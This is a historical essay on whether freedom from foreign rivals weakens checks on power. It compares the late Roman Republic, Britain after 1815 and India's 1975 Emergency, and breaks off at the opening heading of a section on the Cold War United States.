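Tiberius's brother Gaius was tribune in 123 and 122. He passed a law against executing citizens without the people's authority, along with laws on cheap grain, land and the courts. In 121, after a riot in which a consul's attendant died, the Senate decreed that the consul Lucius Opimius should see that the state came to no harm. Opimius used Cretan archers against Gaius and his followers. Ancient writers say that about 3,000 people died, many of them without a trial. A tribune prosecuted Opimius the following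 year, but the assembly acquitted him.

The Senate passed similar decrees in 100, 77, 63 and 49. Sallust's *Histories* gives a version of the proposal from 77, when the former consul Marcus Lepidus was leading an army against Rome. Under this proposal, a temporary head of state, a proconsul and "others who have military power" were to defend the city and see that it came to no harm. It did not list their powers or set an end date for them. During the war with Hannibal, the Romans had met emergencies by appointing a dictator for at most six months. They stopped appointing dictators after 202, so a vague decree against fellow citizens replaced a limited office that they had needed mainly against foreigners. Lasswell expected emergency powers to grow out of foreign danger, but the most harmful ones at Rome appeared after that danger had passed.

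### Why soldiers followed their generals

Roman soldiers had traditionally owned some property, usually a farm they could go back to. In 107 the consul Gaius Marius needed men for the war against Jugurtha and accepted volunteers who owned nothing. The state had already lowered the property requirement and had ignored it in emergencies, so the change was smaller than it sounds. Some Romans attributed Marius's decision to a shortage of eligible men, while others thought he wanted soldiers who would be grateful to him.

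Soldiers had good reason to be grateful to their generals, because the republic gave them no pension. A man without a farm needed land when his service ended, and his general was the person most likely to get it for him. Marius had to work with a violent tribune, Saturninus, to get land for his veterans. Every successful commander after him had the same problem, and the Senate never set up a regular fund to solve it.

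Volunteers also weakened the power of other citizens to refuse military service. In 151 and 138, tribunes had imprisoned consuls to stop them from conscripting men for unpopular wars in Spain. A general who could fill his legions with willing poor men had less to fear from such resistance. Brunt argued that conscription remained common long after Marius, so the change was gradual.

The decisive break came in 88, when the consul Lucius Cornelius Sulla marched on Rome. He had held the command against Mithridates, king of Pontus on the Black Sea, who had overrun the rich province of Asia, but an assembly transferred it to Marius. Sulla went to his troops outside Nola and told them about the transfer. They feared that Marius would take other men to the war and leave them without the plunder, so they stoned to death the officers Marius sent to take over. All but one of Sulla's senior officers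 deserted him, but he led six legions to Rome.

Senators had relied on Roman soldiers to refuse to attack Rome. The officers did refuse, but the ordinary soldiers agreed because they had more to gain from the war in Asia and less to lose at home. They had also just fought a war against Rome's own Italian allies, so they were used to fighting in Italy.

Sulla returned from his campaign in the East, won a civil war and became dictator in 82 with no time limit. He published lists of citizens whom anyone could kill for a reward, and he settled tens of thousands of his veterans on confiscated land. In Sallust's *Histories*, Lepidus tells the Roman people that one man controls the laws, courts, treasury and provinces. He also appeals to Sulla's veterans, saying they have been sent off to swamps and woods while a few favourites took the prizes. Sallust composed the speech himself a generation later,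 but it shows that a Roman who had lived through another civil war thought soldiers would respond to an argument about their share of the rewards.

### From the great commands to one-man rule

Sulla gave up the dictatorship and restored regular elections, but the tribunes did not regain the powers he had taken from them until 70. In 67, when pirates were interrupting Rome's grain supply, the tribune Aulus Gabinius proposed giving Pompey, the most successful general of the day, a three-year command over the whole Mediterranean and its coasts up to fifty Roman miles inland. Another tribune vetoed the proposal. Gabinius called a vote to depose him, as Tiberius Gracchus had done to Octavius, and the tribune withdrew his veto when one more tribe's vote would have removed him. Pompey defeated the pirates in about three months. In 66 the assembly also gave him command of the war against Mithridates.

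Under the system Polybius described, the Senate decided each year whether a general should keep his command. Voters later began making this decision themselves, for years at a time. These decisions were democratic and popular, but they gave future voters very little control over the general.

Pompey conquered much of the Near East and gave each of his soldiers at least 1,500 denarii, about twelve years of ordinary pay. When he returned in 62, he dismissed them, as the law required. Loyal soldiers and enormous wealth were not enough to end the republic unless the general was willing to use them. The Senate then spent two years blocking land grants for Pompey's veterans and approval of his settlement in the East. He made a private alliance with Julius Caesar and the very rich Marcus Crassus, and Caesar pushed the land law through as consul in 59. When Caesar's fellow consul tried to stop it,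 a crowd drove him out of the Forum.

Caesar received command of Gaul for five years and later for another five. He raised extra legions at his own expense before the state agreed to pay for them, and he doubled his soldiers' pay. The Senate's control of supplies, which Polybius had described as a check on every consul in the field, no longer restrained a commander who could pay an army out of conquered territory. In January 49 the Senate ordered Caesar to give up his command. Two tribunes vetoed the order, the Senate passed its emergency decree, and Caesar led his troops into Italy, claiming to defend the tribunes' rights. By early 44 he was dictator for life.

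A group of senators murdered Julius Caesar in March 44 BC, but they had no plan for his armies. Caesar's heir Octavian, who was eighteen, offered 500 denarii to each of Caesar's veterans who joined him. The following year he marched on Rome and demanded the consulship. He later defeated his former partner Mark Antony, and in 30 BC he seized the treasure of Egypt. In 27 BC he announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people. They gave him the name Augustus and a ten-year command over the provinces where most of the legions were stationed. Romans kept electing consuls, but nobody could use the office against him. In AD 6 he created a permanent fund for soldiers' retirement, which tied their future to the emperor instead of to whichever general they served.

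### What Nasica, Polybius and Sallust claimed

According to tradition, the senator Scipio Nasica predicted the trouble before Carthage fell. His son was the priest who later led the attack on Tiberius Gracchus. In Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Elder*, Cato ended every speech by demanding that Rome destroy Carthage, and Nasica ended his by asking Rome to spare it. Plutarch says Nasica "probably" wanted fear to act as a bridle on the common people, who were escaping the Senate's control. This argument is more oligarchic than modern summaries suggest, because it was about making the people obey senators, not about stopping senators from abusing their power.

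Cato's less discussed answer, according to Plutarch, was that a people drunk with power should not live under threat from an old enemy now sobered by misfortune. He wanted Romans to remove outside threats so that they would be free to correct their failings at home. This resembles the hopeful half of the garrison-state thesis, that safety makes reform possible.

Rehman has good reason to suspect that Nasica never used this argument. Vogel-Weidemann points out that in the surviving summary of Livy's history, Nasica objects only that Rome did not yet have a just cause for war, and Polybius likewise reports that senators argued about foreign opinion. Matthias Gelzer accepted the famous debate as a real dispute over policy, but later scholars, including Wilhelm Hoffmann and Klaus Bringmann, doubted that anyone around 150 BC would have worried about keeping an enemy for the sake of harmony at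 home. Some suspect that the Greek philosopher Posidonius invented the argument decades later. If so, it was meant to explain civil violence that had already happened, and it loses its value as a prediction.

Polybius arguably predicted the Republic's fall. Once a state has survived great dangers and won uncontested supremacy, he wrote, people live more extravagantly and compete more fiercely for office. Citizens who resent the greedy and listen to flatterers then refuse to obey their leaders and demand most of everything for themselves. They call the result freedom and democracy, but Polybius called it mob-rule. Elsewhere he wrote that mobs end up finding a new master. He was right about the competition for office and the final master, but he did not foresee that the armies would be the main cause of the Republic's fall.

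His forecast also depends less on the loss of an enemy than it seems to. Polybius thought every constitution grows and decays by nature, so he would have expected Rome to decline eventually even if Carthage had survived. He evidently hadn't made up his mind, though, because in another passage of *The Histories* he is much more optimistic. There he says that when success makes Romans idle and arrogant, the consuls, Senate and people can still block one another, and so the state corrects itself.

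Sallust gave three different accounts of Rome's decline after the fall of Carthage. In *Catiline's War*, the desire for power and then for money grows once Carthage has perished, but Paleo-Paz notes that the serious decline begins only when Sulla returns from the East, more than sixty years later. In *The War with Jugurtha*, the decline follows Carthage's fall much more closely. In this version a few nobles take over the state, and Sallust says they won because they were organised, while the commons were numerous but divided.

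By the time he wrote the *Histories*, Sallust no longer believed in a harmonious early republic. He says powerful men had committed outrages from the beginning. After the expulsion of the kings, they behaved fairly only while they feared the exiled king Tarquin and a war with the Etruscans. Once those fears had gone, they treated the plebs like slaves, until the plebs took up arms, occupied two hills and won the right to tribunes. The second war with Carthage then ended the quarrels for a while.

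Paleo-Paz thinks Sallust kept moving the origin of discord further back as he grew more pessimistic. *Cycles of History*, a conference paper on Sallust's early Rome, argues that Sallust had always believed in alternating periods of faction and concord, and idealised the early Romans in his first work to make its villain, Catiline, look worse. On either reading, Sallust's final version has the plebs fighting "continual wars" while the nobles oppressed them, so it took a terrifying enemy, not just an ordinary one, to unite Rome. Romans also gained the tribunate, their most democratic check, through a bitter conflict at home, so division can produce strong checks, and unity does not guarantee them.

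In *The City of God*, which he wrote after the Goths sacked Rome in 410, Augustine quoted Sallust to show that Romans had been corrupt long before they became Christians. He argued that if they had behaved well only out of fear, they had never been very virtuous.

### Evidence against the thesis

Some checks grew stronger after Carthage fell. Romans had voted aloud, which let patrons and creditors hear how their dependants voted. A law of 139 introduced written, secret ballots for elections. Further laws extended them to most trials before the people in 137, to legislation in 131 and to treason trials in 107. Marius, as tribune in 119, narrowed the walkways to the ballot baskets so that nobles couldn't look at people's votes. Romans plainly still cared about their rights after their feared enemy was gone. But these laws did not restrain generals, and in the same decades force began to determine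 how much votes mattered.

Marius's career poses another problem for the thesis. In 105 the Cimbri and their allies, migrating peoples from northern Europe, destroyed two Roman armies at Arausio in southern Gaul. In Sallust's account, translated in *How to End a History with a Cliffhanger* on the classics website Sententiae Antiquae, all Italy shook with fear, and voters made Marius consul while he was still in Africa. They re-elected him every year until 100, although a law barred anyone from being consul twice. Romans abandoned the limit that best prevented one-man rule because they were frightened, as the garrison-state thesis predicts.

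A supporter of Sallust could reply that fear of the Cimbri had concentrated power in Marius's hands, and that the quarrels came back almost as soon as the fear was over. Marius finished off the Cimbri in 101. In 100 his ally Saturninus used gangs to control the assembly, Saturninus's supporters murdered a candidate for consul, and the Senate passed its emergency decree. But Saturninus had already used violence in 103, with the Cimbri still undefeated, so the victory alone can't explain the return of faction.

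The economic explanation is also in dispute. In the traditional version, long service overseas ruined small farmers, and rich men bought their land and worked it with slaves captured in the same wars. Sallust complained that powerful neighbours drove soldiers' parents and small children from their homes. Keith Hopkins developed a systematic model of this process in *Conquerors and Slaves* (1978), arguing that war took peasants away from their farms and supplied the money and slaves to replace them. If he was right, conquest produced the landless men who later followed Sulla and Caesar.

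Nathan Rosenstein, in *Rome at War* (2004), disputes the claim that empire made the soldiers poor. Roman men married late and usually served in the army before marrying, and he calculates that most families had enough labour to run a small farm without them. He thinks the trouble in 133 BC arose because too many heirs were dividing too little land. Luuk de Ligt, in *Peasants, Citizens and Soldiers* (2012), also argues that growth in the citizen population explains much of the rural poverty. Their work does less to weaken the claim that poor soldiers depended on their generals, because soldiers without land needed it on discharge, whatever had caused their poverty.

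Erich Gruen raised a broader objection in *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974). He found that elections, courts and lawmaking mostly went on as usual until 49, and concluded that civil war, rather than earlier decline, destroyed the republic. His argument is a useful warning against treating every scandal after 146 as a step towards Augustus. But 53 began without consuls because of bribery and disorder, and in 52, after rioters burned down the Senate house, the Senate made Pompey sole consul. Sulla had shown long before that a general could take Rome. The institutions still worked in most years, but they could not survive a determined commander, and Rome kept giving commanders the means to overthrow them.

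### Wealth, distance and the missing rival

In his *Discourses on Livy*, Niccolò Machiavelli gave expansion more weight than the loss of fear in explaining the republic's fall. He accepted that Romans chose worse consuls once they no longer feared a war. He defended the early quarrels between the plebs and the Senate because they had produced good laws, but he blamed the end of the republic on disputes over land and the habit of extending generals' commands. The farther away Romans fought, the more often they left a general in place. Few men then gained experience of command, and the army came to regard its general as its leader and forgot the Senate.

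Montesquieu made a similar argument in his 1734 *Considerations* on Roman greatness and decline. He argued that soldiers who spent years beyond the Alps or overseas lost the outlook of citizens, and that generals who controlled armies and kingdoms no longer felt they had to obey. He too thought a free state needed some conflict, and he distrusted any republic in which everybody was quiet.

This mechanism fits the record from Sulla to Caesar better than moral decay does. Rome's dominance brought in the Macedonian treasure that replaced the tax, the Asian plunder that Sulla's men wanted and the Gallic money that paid Caesar's legions. It also put governors in distant provinces such as Gaul, where the tribunes could not reach them and the Senate could not easily replace them without an army of its own.

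The separate effect of losing a rival is harder to establish, but the war with Hannibal offers a partial comparison. Scipio, who later won at Zama, held commands for nearly ten years in Spain, Sicily and Africa, and his soldiers had reason to be devoted to him. He still obeyed the Senate. Long commands alone were therefore not enough to bring down the republic. Fear of Hannibal may have kept Scipio obedient, but his soldiers were also more likely to own farms than those of later commanders, and the Senate had more control over his supplies.

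Later Romans also fought one another despite facing a dangerous enemy. When Sulla and Marius quarrelled over who should fight Mithridates, he held the province of Asia, and his supporters there had already massacred tens of thousands of Italians. Mithridates frightened Romans in Asia but did not threaten Rome itself, and both men treated the command against him as a prize.

Safety from foreign enemies did make civil war less dangerous. At Athens, men who overthrew the constitution looked to Persia or Sparta for help, and citizens feared that an enemy would take advantage of their divisions. Roman commanders could fight over Italy without much risk that a foreign power would conquer it. In 40 BC the Parthians, who ruled Iran and Mesopotamia, overran Syria and pushed into Asia Minor. Antony was on his way to fight them when he heard that Octavian had defeated his brother in Italy. He sailed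 west to confront Octavian first.

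## Britain after 1815 and India after 1971

Rome's generals could march on their own capital because their soldiers looked to them for land and pay. In Britain, the Duke of Wellington came out of the Napoleonic Wars as celebrated as Pompey. In May 1832 King William IV asked him to form a government to replace the ministers who were pressing for parliamentary reform, but Wellington couldn't find enough politicians willing to serve. He gave up, and the reform became law within a month.

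Britain and India both won dominance by war, Britain at sea in 1815 and India within South Asia in 1971, but their politics then moved in opposite directions. In the first years of peace, British ministers imprisoned some reformers and cavalry killed others, but over the next seven decades Parliament gave most men the vote. Indians already had universal suffrage when their army defeated Pakistan, but three and a half years later their prime minister was holding her opponents in prison without trial. India had taken its system of government largely from Britain, and ministers in both countries depended on an elected lower house. The form of government alone therefore can't explain the difference.

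Britain in 1815 had a king, a House of Lords and very few voters, but it is still a useful test of the claim because its government was subject to checks that could have been lost. Ministers could not tax without the consent of the House of Commons, and the law that kept the army under military discipline lapsed unless Parliament renewed it every year. No other fleet could match the Royal Navy, although French steamships caused several invasion scares in the 1840s and 1850s.

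### The Commons takes away the war tax

Nine months after Waterloo, the British government asked to keep the income tax, its best source of wartime money. Harper (2016), in *Resist, or be ruined!*, traces the tax, officially called the property tax, to 1799, during the war with France. The chancellor of the exchequer, Nicholas Vansittart, wanted to continue it to pay for the large army and navy that the Commons had already approved.

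On 18 March 1816, the day of the vote, about thirty towns and counties sent petitions, according to Hansard's *Petitions Against the Property Tax*. A few supported the tax, but most opposed it, and some also criticized the army. Petitioners from Kent objected to large standing armies in peacetime, and Hansard reports a similar complaint from the freeholders of Surrey six days earlier.

Sir William Curtis, the MP for the City of London, presented a petition from 22,000 merchants, bankers and traders. He had supported the tax the year before, when Napoleon returned from exile and Britain had to fight him again. Now, he said, "that enemy no longer was an object of dread", and he saw no reason to let officials go on searching merchants' books.

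Vansittart denied that anyone had promised to end the tax with the war. He said that William Pitt, the prime minister who introduced it, had meant it to run for one year of peace for every year of war, and that members of Parliament could hardly promise never to reconsider a useful measure. The Treasury expected to win the vote by 40 but lost by 37. In a letter reprinted in *The repeal of income tax (1816)*, the foreign secretary Lord Castlereagh told the Prince Regent that the defeat left £12 million of clear revenue to meet £30 million of spending. The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, then cut spending, as Law & Liberty's *Reforming a Fiscal Revolution* recounts, and Britain had no income tax again until 1842.

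British taxpayers became more demanding after 1815 because peace removed the government's best argument for taxing them. Sallust had expected citizens to stop watching their leaders once they felt safe. Rome had also stopped taxing its citizens' property after a great victory, but it could afford to because it had the treasure of Macedon. Castlereagh had no comparable treasure, so he had to accept a smaller state.

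The people who won this vote mostly owned property. Without the income tax, the government relied more on taxes on goods, which took a larger share of poor people's income. Part of that revenue paid interest on the £834 million national debt to the rich families who had lent the money. During the debate a Mr Alexander said that his constituents were content to bear the tax. Another member pointed out that Alexander sat for Old Sarum, an almost deserted borough, and had only one constituent.

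### Repression in peacetime

The economy slumped after the war, and hundreds of thousands of discharged soldiers and sailors needed work. Crowds gathered to demand cheaper food and votes for working men. In March 1817, after a riot in London and an attack on the Prince Regent's coach, Parliament suspended habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a judge decide whether the detention is lawful. Ministers held a few dozen people without trial, let the suspension end in early 1818, and then passed an act protecting officials from lawsuits over what they had done.

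On 16 August 1819 around 60,000 people met at St Peter's Field in Manchester to hear the radical speaker Henry Hunt. The magistrates sent part-time local cavalry to arrest him, and regular cavalry followed. The cavalry killed about 18 people and injured several hundred. The government thanked the magistrates. People soon called the killing "Peterloo", a bitter play on Waterloo. In December Parliament passed the Six Acts, which restricted large meetings, taxed cheap political papers, banned private military drill and let magistrates search for weapons.

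These events fit the fear-of-enemy thesis fairly well, since Britain held together against Napoleon and began to quarrel internally soon after beating him. They don't fit a simple version of the garrison-state thesis, because the government became harsher when Britain was safe from invasion. Ministers were also reusing a wartime method, since Pitt had suspended habeas corpus in 1794 and again in 1798, during the war with France, when the government feared that British radicals would help the French.

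But each suspension had an end date, and the act against large meetings also expired in the 1820s. A government with a comfortable majority could renew such laws, as it did once in 1817, but it had to go back to Parliament and defend them again in public.

### Who gained the vote

Before 1832, at most three per cent of the English population could vote. Large industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of Parliament, while landowners chose the members for many decayed boroughs. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished the worst of these boroughs, gave seats to the new cities and extended the vote to town householders whose property was worth £10 a year. According to the encyclopedia article *Reform Acts*, the number of voters rose from 435,000 to 653,000. The act of 1867 gave the vote to working-class householders in towns, adding 938,000 voters to the existing 1,056,000. The act of 1884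 did the same for men in the countryside and raised the electorate of the whole United Kingdom from about 3 million to 5 million.

The first act left most men without a vote. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, combined the voting registers with the census and found that at most 16.6 per cent of adult men could vote in 1847. The true figure was probably nearer 15 per cent, because men with property in several places could register in each. Rates varied widely. At most one man in fifty could vote in the Irish county constituency of Mayo, while more than half of the men of Beverley in Yorkshire may have been on the register. Spychal says that the system between 1832 and 1868 was not a democracy.

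According to UK Parliament, about 40 per cent of men and all women still had no vote after the changes of 1884 and 1885. But Britain was clearly becoming more democratic. In 1872 it introduced the secret ballot, which made it harder for landlords and employers to punish people for how they voted.

Voters and members of Parliament also kept some control over war. In 1855 the Commons voted for an inquiry into the mismanagement of the Crimean War and brought down the government. In 1857 it censured Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, for going to war with China. He called an election on the issue and won, so voters who could check their leaders still supported a war, as they had at Athens.

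### Explanations for British reform

Hintze's theory implies that the navy deserves much of the credit, because it let Britain manage with few soldiers at home. Britain did cut its army from well over 200,000 men to about 100,000 after Waterloo, and it stationed many of them in the colonies. But the government still had enough force at home to break up a crowd. Part-time horsemen began the attack at Peterloo, and regular troops later suppressed much larger disturbances in the countryside. The navy may have kept ministers from ruling permanently by force, but they still used force when they were frightened.

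Ireland offers a partial comparison within the same kingdom. The government kept a large garrison there and passed many special laws against disorder. In 1829 Parliament let Catholics sit in the Commons, but it also raised the property qualification for voting in Irish counties, which cut the county electorate from over 200,000 to under 40,000. By 1847 at most 7.5 per cent of Irish men could vote, against 20.8 per cent in England. This gap fits the idea that a large army makes it easier to ignore people, but it may also reflect Ireland's poverty, since the vote depended on property. Spychal also blames an unwieldy registration system that kept potential voters off the rolls.

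Parliament's control of money better explains why the executive stayed limited than why more people got the vote. The Commons of 1816 forced ministers to shrink the state, yet it represented a tiny electorate and showed no wish to share its power. Its control mattered again when Wellington failed to form a government, because a ministry without a majority in the Commons would have struggled to raise money. His old soldiers also had pay and pensions from the state, so they didn't need him to seize power to get their reward. Roman generals had used foreign plunder to fund themselves and reward their soldiers.

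Fear of revolution is the best-tested explanation. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began breaking threshing machines, and similar attacks and arson spread across southern and eastern England. People called these the Swing riots after "Captain Swing", the invented name signed on threatening letters. Voters went to the polls just before the worst of the riots and again in the spring of 1831. The second election was effectively a referendum on a reform bill that the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed.

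Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, used a list of 2,818 riots to count how many occurred within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats that reformers won, adjusting for how each constituency had voted in 1826. On average, reformers' share of a constituency's seats rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. By their simplest estimate, the riots account for about half of that increase.

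This comparison could mislead if riots broke out where voters already wanted reform. Aidt and Franck addressed this by using each constituency's travelling time from Sevenoaks in Kent, because the riots spread along the roads from there. Travelling time helps predict how many riots occurred nearby, but it shouldn't otherwise affect the vote. This method gave much larger estimates. The share of reformers elected was about 28 percentage points higher in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots than in the quarter with the fewest. Local riots did not predict the results of the 1826 or 1835 elections, which gives the finding some support. However, travelling time predicts the riots poorly once latitude and longitude are taken into account, which makes the method weaker than it looks.

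Aidt and Franck conclude that the Whigs would not have won their majority without the violence. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, their later study of the vote of 22 March 1831, complicates this conclusion. The bill survived its second reading in the Commons that day by 302 to 301. Violent unrest in towns had some influence on members, but they detected no influence from rural unrest. Petitions and peaceful public meetings mattered more than violence. Some members also supported the bill because their counties stood to gain seats.

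Both results can be right. Voters in small market towns lived near the haystacks that rioters burned, while most members of Parliament did not live in the places they represented. The prime minister, Charles Grey, wanted to satisfy respectable property owners before they sided with the poor, and described his aim as "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". The farm labourers who had rioted did not get the vote in 1832.

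The elite's fear of revolution did not depend on a foreign army, so it could survive Britain's victory. Foreign danger may still have affected how rulers responded to that fear. In the 1790s, when Britain was at war with France, ministers treated reformers as possible traitors. In 1830 the French overthrew their king again, but no French army threatened Britain, and a British government chose to make concessions. This difference gives the garrison-state thesis some support. But the thesis can't explain why ministers who were equally safe in 1819 chose repression. The change of governing party in 1830 explains more of the contrast between 1819 and 1830. Pitt himself had proposed a modest reform of Parliament in 1785, before the war, so peace may have allowed an older movement to resume, as the domestic view predicts.

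### The worry about India

Some Britons, most forcefully the politician Edmund Burke, thought empire might corrupt their country in the way Roman writers described. Employees of the East India Company, a trading company that had conquered much of India, came home with fortunes and bought seats in Parliament. In 1785 Burke accused one of them, Paul Benfield, of controlling eight seats. He later led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the Company's former governor-general, and warned that the men the House of Commons was prosecuting for crimes in India might one day fill its seats. The trial lasted from 1788 to 1795, and Hastings was acquitted.

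Burke's fear was reasonable, because seats were for sale. But Parliament put the Company under government supervision in 1784 and had to renew its charter every twenty years. The Reform Act then abolished many of the boroughs that a rich man could buy outright. Indian wealth enriched particular families and helped British finances, but ministers still had to ask the Commons for taxes.

An army paid for by Indians was potentially more dangerous. By the 1820s the East India Company had more than 200,000 soldiers, about twice as many as the British army, and paid them from Indian taxes. When Parliament took over the Company's territories in 1858, it barred the government from spending Indian revenue on military operations outside India without the consent of both Houses, except to meet an invasion or another sudden emergency. In 1867 Lord Cranborne, a future prime minister, complained that Britain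 was tempted to treat India as a barracks from which it could draw troops for nothing.

In 1878 the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, sent about 7,000 Indian soldiers to Malta during a dispute with Russia, without asking Parliament first. The opposition argued that this broke the Bill of Rights of 1689, which forbids the Crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The Commons rejected the complaint by a large majority. Indian soldiers therefore made it easier for British ministers to act abroad without asking Parliament. Unlike Caesar, who used his legions from Gaul to seize power in Rome, no British government used these soldiers against people in Britain.

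Indians had almost none of these protections. In 1818, the year Britain restored habeas corpus at home, the Company issued a regulation in Bengal that let it detain people indefinitely without trial. The regulation remained in use until independence in 1947. The Indian constitution of 1950 gave citizens a long list of rights but expressly permitted preventive detention, which means imprisoning people for what they might do.

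### Wartime powers after a victory

In 1971 Pakistan's army tried to crush a movement for self-rule in its eastern half, and about ten million refugees fled to India. War between India and Pakistan began on 3 December and ended on 16 December, when some 90,000 Pakistani soldiers and officials surrendered at Dhaka. East Pakistan became Bangladesh, which left Pakistan with less than half of its former population. No other state in South Asia could then threaten India.

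India's dominance did not extend beyond South Asia. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. India signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in August 1971, partly to deter China and the United States from helping Pakistan. Because the Chinese threat remained, the Indian case is evidence of what happens to a government's wartime powers after a clear victory, but not of what happens to a republic with no enemy to fear.

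On the first day of the war, the president had proclaimed an emergency on the ground of external aggression. While the proclamation was in force, several constitutional freedoms, including those of speech and assembly, no longer limited what the state could do. India and Pakistan signed a peace agreement in July 1972, but the Indian government kept the proclamation in force. Once both houses of Parliament had approved a proclamation, the constitution allowed it to continue without renewal until the president revoked it on the government's advice.

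The government had also proclaimed an emergency in October 1962, when China attacked, and kept it in force until January 1968, although the fighting lasted only about a month. Ministers held on to their powers after India's defeat in 1962 as well as its victory in 1971, so the habit doesn't seem to have depended on winning.

Parliament passed another important law, the Maintenance of Internal Security Act (MISA), in July 1971, five months before the war. It let officials detain people without trial to protect security or public order. Courts restrained its use to some extent. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a wartime amendment that allowed longer detention without review by an advisory board.

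The government also used these powers in peacetime. In May 1974, when railway workers went on strike, it arrested thousands of them under MISA and the Defence of India Rules, which it had issued for the war. In November, almost three years after the fighting ended, it used the 1971 proclamation to stop people detained as smugglers from asking a court to enforce their rights.

### The Emergency of 1975

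On 12 June 1975 a judge of the Allahabad High Court ruled that the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had broken electoral law in 1971. Her campaign had used a government employee and relied on state officials to prepare her rallies. The judge cancelled her election to Parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. On 24 June the Supreme Court allowed her to remain prime minister during her appeal, but not to vote in Parliament. The next day the opposition leader Jayaprakash Narayan told a large rally in Delhi that soldiers and police should not obey illegal orders.

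That night the president signed a second proclamation of emergency at Gandhi's request, this time on the ground of internal disturbance. The cabinet learned of it the next morning. By then the police had begun arresting opposition leaders, and the authorities had cut off electricity to many of Delhi's newspapers.

Sushil Kumar, a Delhi official, thought ordinary criminal procedure made more sense for the first arrests. According to an account published by Scroll.in, his superiors insisted on the Maintenance of Internal Security Act (MISA) because it would let them bypass the courts. Kumar later testified that an aide to the prime minister had spoken so threateningly that he feared for himself if he delayed the warrants. Officials can restrain a government by refusing its orders, but only if enough of them refuse together, and Kumar was alone with a few hours to decide.

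The best evidence on the number of prisoners comes from the government that followed. Its home minister told Parliament that officials had detained 34,630 people under MISA between 25 June 1975 and 19 March 1977 (Parliament of India, *Written Answers*, 1977). In 28,386 of these cases, the government had used a provision that let it withhold its reasons. A retired chief justice, J. C. Shah, then led an official inquiry from May 1977 to August 1978, according to the Archives of Contemporary India. Republic World reports that the inquiry counted about 111,000 people arrested or detained. This total also includes people held under the Defence of India Rules.

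The commission also examined much pettier abuses. The information minister approved action against films in which the singer Kishore Kumar appeared, because Kumar had supposedly misbehaved towards ministry officials. A sterilisation campaign was far worse. Officials had to meet quotas, and they often forced or threatened poor men into having the operation.

Nine regional High Courts held that prisoners could still challenge an unlawful detention. In April 1976 the Supreme Court overruled them by four votes to one. The president had suspended the right to go to court to enforce personal liberty, and the majority decided that this left prisoners unable to obtain habeas corpus. The government's lawyer accepted that even if an officer killed someone out of spite, there would be no remedy while the Emergency lasted. Justice H. R. Khanna, the lone dissenter, was next in line to become chief justice,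 but in January 1977 the government appointed a more junior judge instead.

Parliament also failed to check Gandhi. Her Congress party had a large majority, and many opposition members were in prison. Both houses approved constitutional amendments to protect her election and limit the courts. They also postponed the general election due in early 1976. The constitution allowed this only during an emergency, so the emergency let members stay in office longer.

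### Whether the victory caused it

Gandhi already had strong control of her party and of Parliament before the victory over Pakistan, which makes it harder to argue that the victory made her too strong to restrain. She had won about two-thirds of the seats in Parliament in March 1971, nine months before the war, with a campaign against poverty. The electoral offences that the court punished came from that campaign. The victory did make her very popular, and Congress won most of the state elections of 1972.

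By 1975 the victory over Pakistan brought Indira Gandhi little political benefit. Drought, the cost of the war and the refugees, and the 1973 rise in oil prices had hurt the economy. Wholesale prices rose by more than 20 per cent a year for two years. Students in Gujarat forced out their state government in 1974, and Jayaprakash Narayan led a similar movement in Bihar. On the day in June 1975 when a court voided her own election to parliament, Gandhi also learned that Congress had done badly in the Gujarat state election. She took emergency powers when she was losing support, and the court ruling is the most likely reason she did so that month.

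The war did give Gandhi some advantages. Officials had three years of practice using the Defence of India Rules against strikers, and citizens had lived under a proclamation of emergency since 1971 without much change in their daily lives. But she probably did not need these advantages. The constitution had allowed an emergency for internal disturbance since 1950, and she obtained a new proclamation in one night. The Shah Commission, as quoted by The South First, said that this ease "should be a warning to the citizens of the country".

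Neither Sallust nor Lasswell describes the Indian case very well. The Chinese threat did not unite Indian politicians or make them careful, contrary to what Sallust would have expected. Civilians gave the orders and the police made the arrests, whereas soldiers take power in Lasswell's garrison state. Gandhi did fit Lasswell's account in one respect, by repeatedly claiming that foreign powers were plotting against India and using that danger to justify keeping her opponents in prison.

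### How India restored its checks

In January 1977 Gandhi unexpectedly called an election for March and released many of her opponents. Historians still disagree about why. She may have believed reports that she would win, and she may have wanted to regain her reputation as a democrat. Congress fell from about 350 seats to about 150, and Gandhi lost her own seat to Raj Narain, who had brought the court case against her. Her government revoked the second proclamation on 21 March before leaving office, and its successor ended the one from 1971 a few days later. Gandhi's government had jailed both the new prime minister, Morarji Desai, and his home minister, Charan Singh.

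Voters checked the prime minister's power after judges, officials and legislators had failed to, but only once she called an election. If she had postponed it again, nobody would have had an obvious legal way to stop her, so India's case is less reassuring than the election result suggests.

The new Parliament tried to make another emergency harder to declare and prolong. Under the 44th Amendment of 1978, a government can declare one only for war, external aggression or armed rebellion, and no longer for "internal disturbance". The cabinet must put its advice to the president in writing. Parliament must approve the proclamation within a month, by two-thirds of the members voting, and renew it every six months. The lower house can end it at any time by a simple majority. The government can no longer suspend the right to go to court to protect life and personal liberty.

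Under the renewal rule, India, like Britain in 1816, had a wartime power that would end unless the legislature voted to keep it. Parliament repealed MISA, but preventive detention survived. Gandhi returned to office in January 1980 and passed a new detention law, the National Security Act, before the end of the year. The 44th Amendment also contained a clause to shorten the time officials could hold people without review, but successive governments never brought it into force.

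## The United States from nuclear monopoly to the end of the Cold War, 1945–1991

The United States came out of the Second World War with no hostile neighbour, whereas India still bordered China, a stronger rival, after its victory in 1971. The United States also had the only atomic bombs, and it kept that monopoly for four years. American leaders did not use the bomb to impose their rule on other countries, but in those years they created secrecy rules and security agencies that lasted for the rest of the century. The president's power grew faster after the monopoly ended. Congress made its most serious attempt to reduce that power in the 1970s, when Soviet missiles could have destroyed most large American cities.

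### How dominant the United States was

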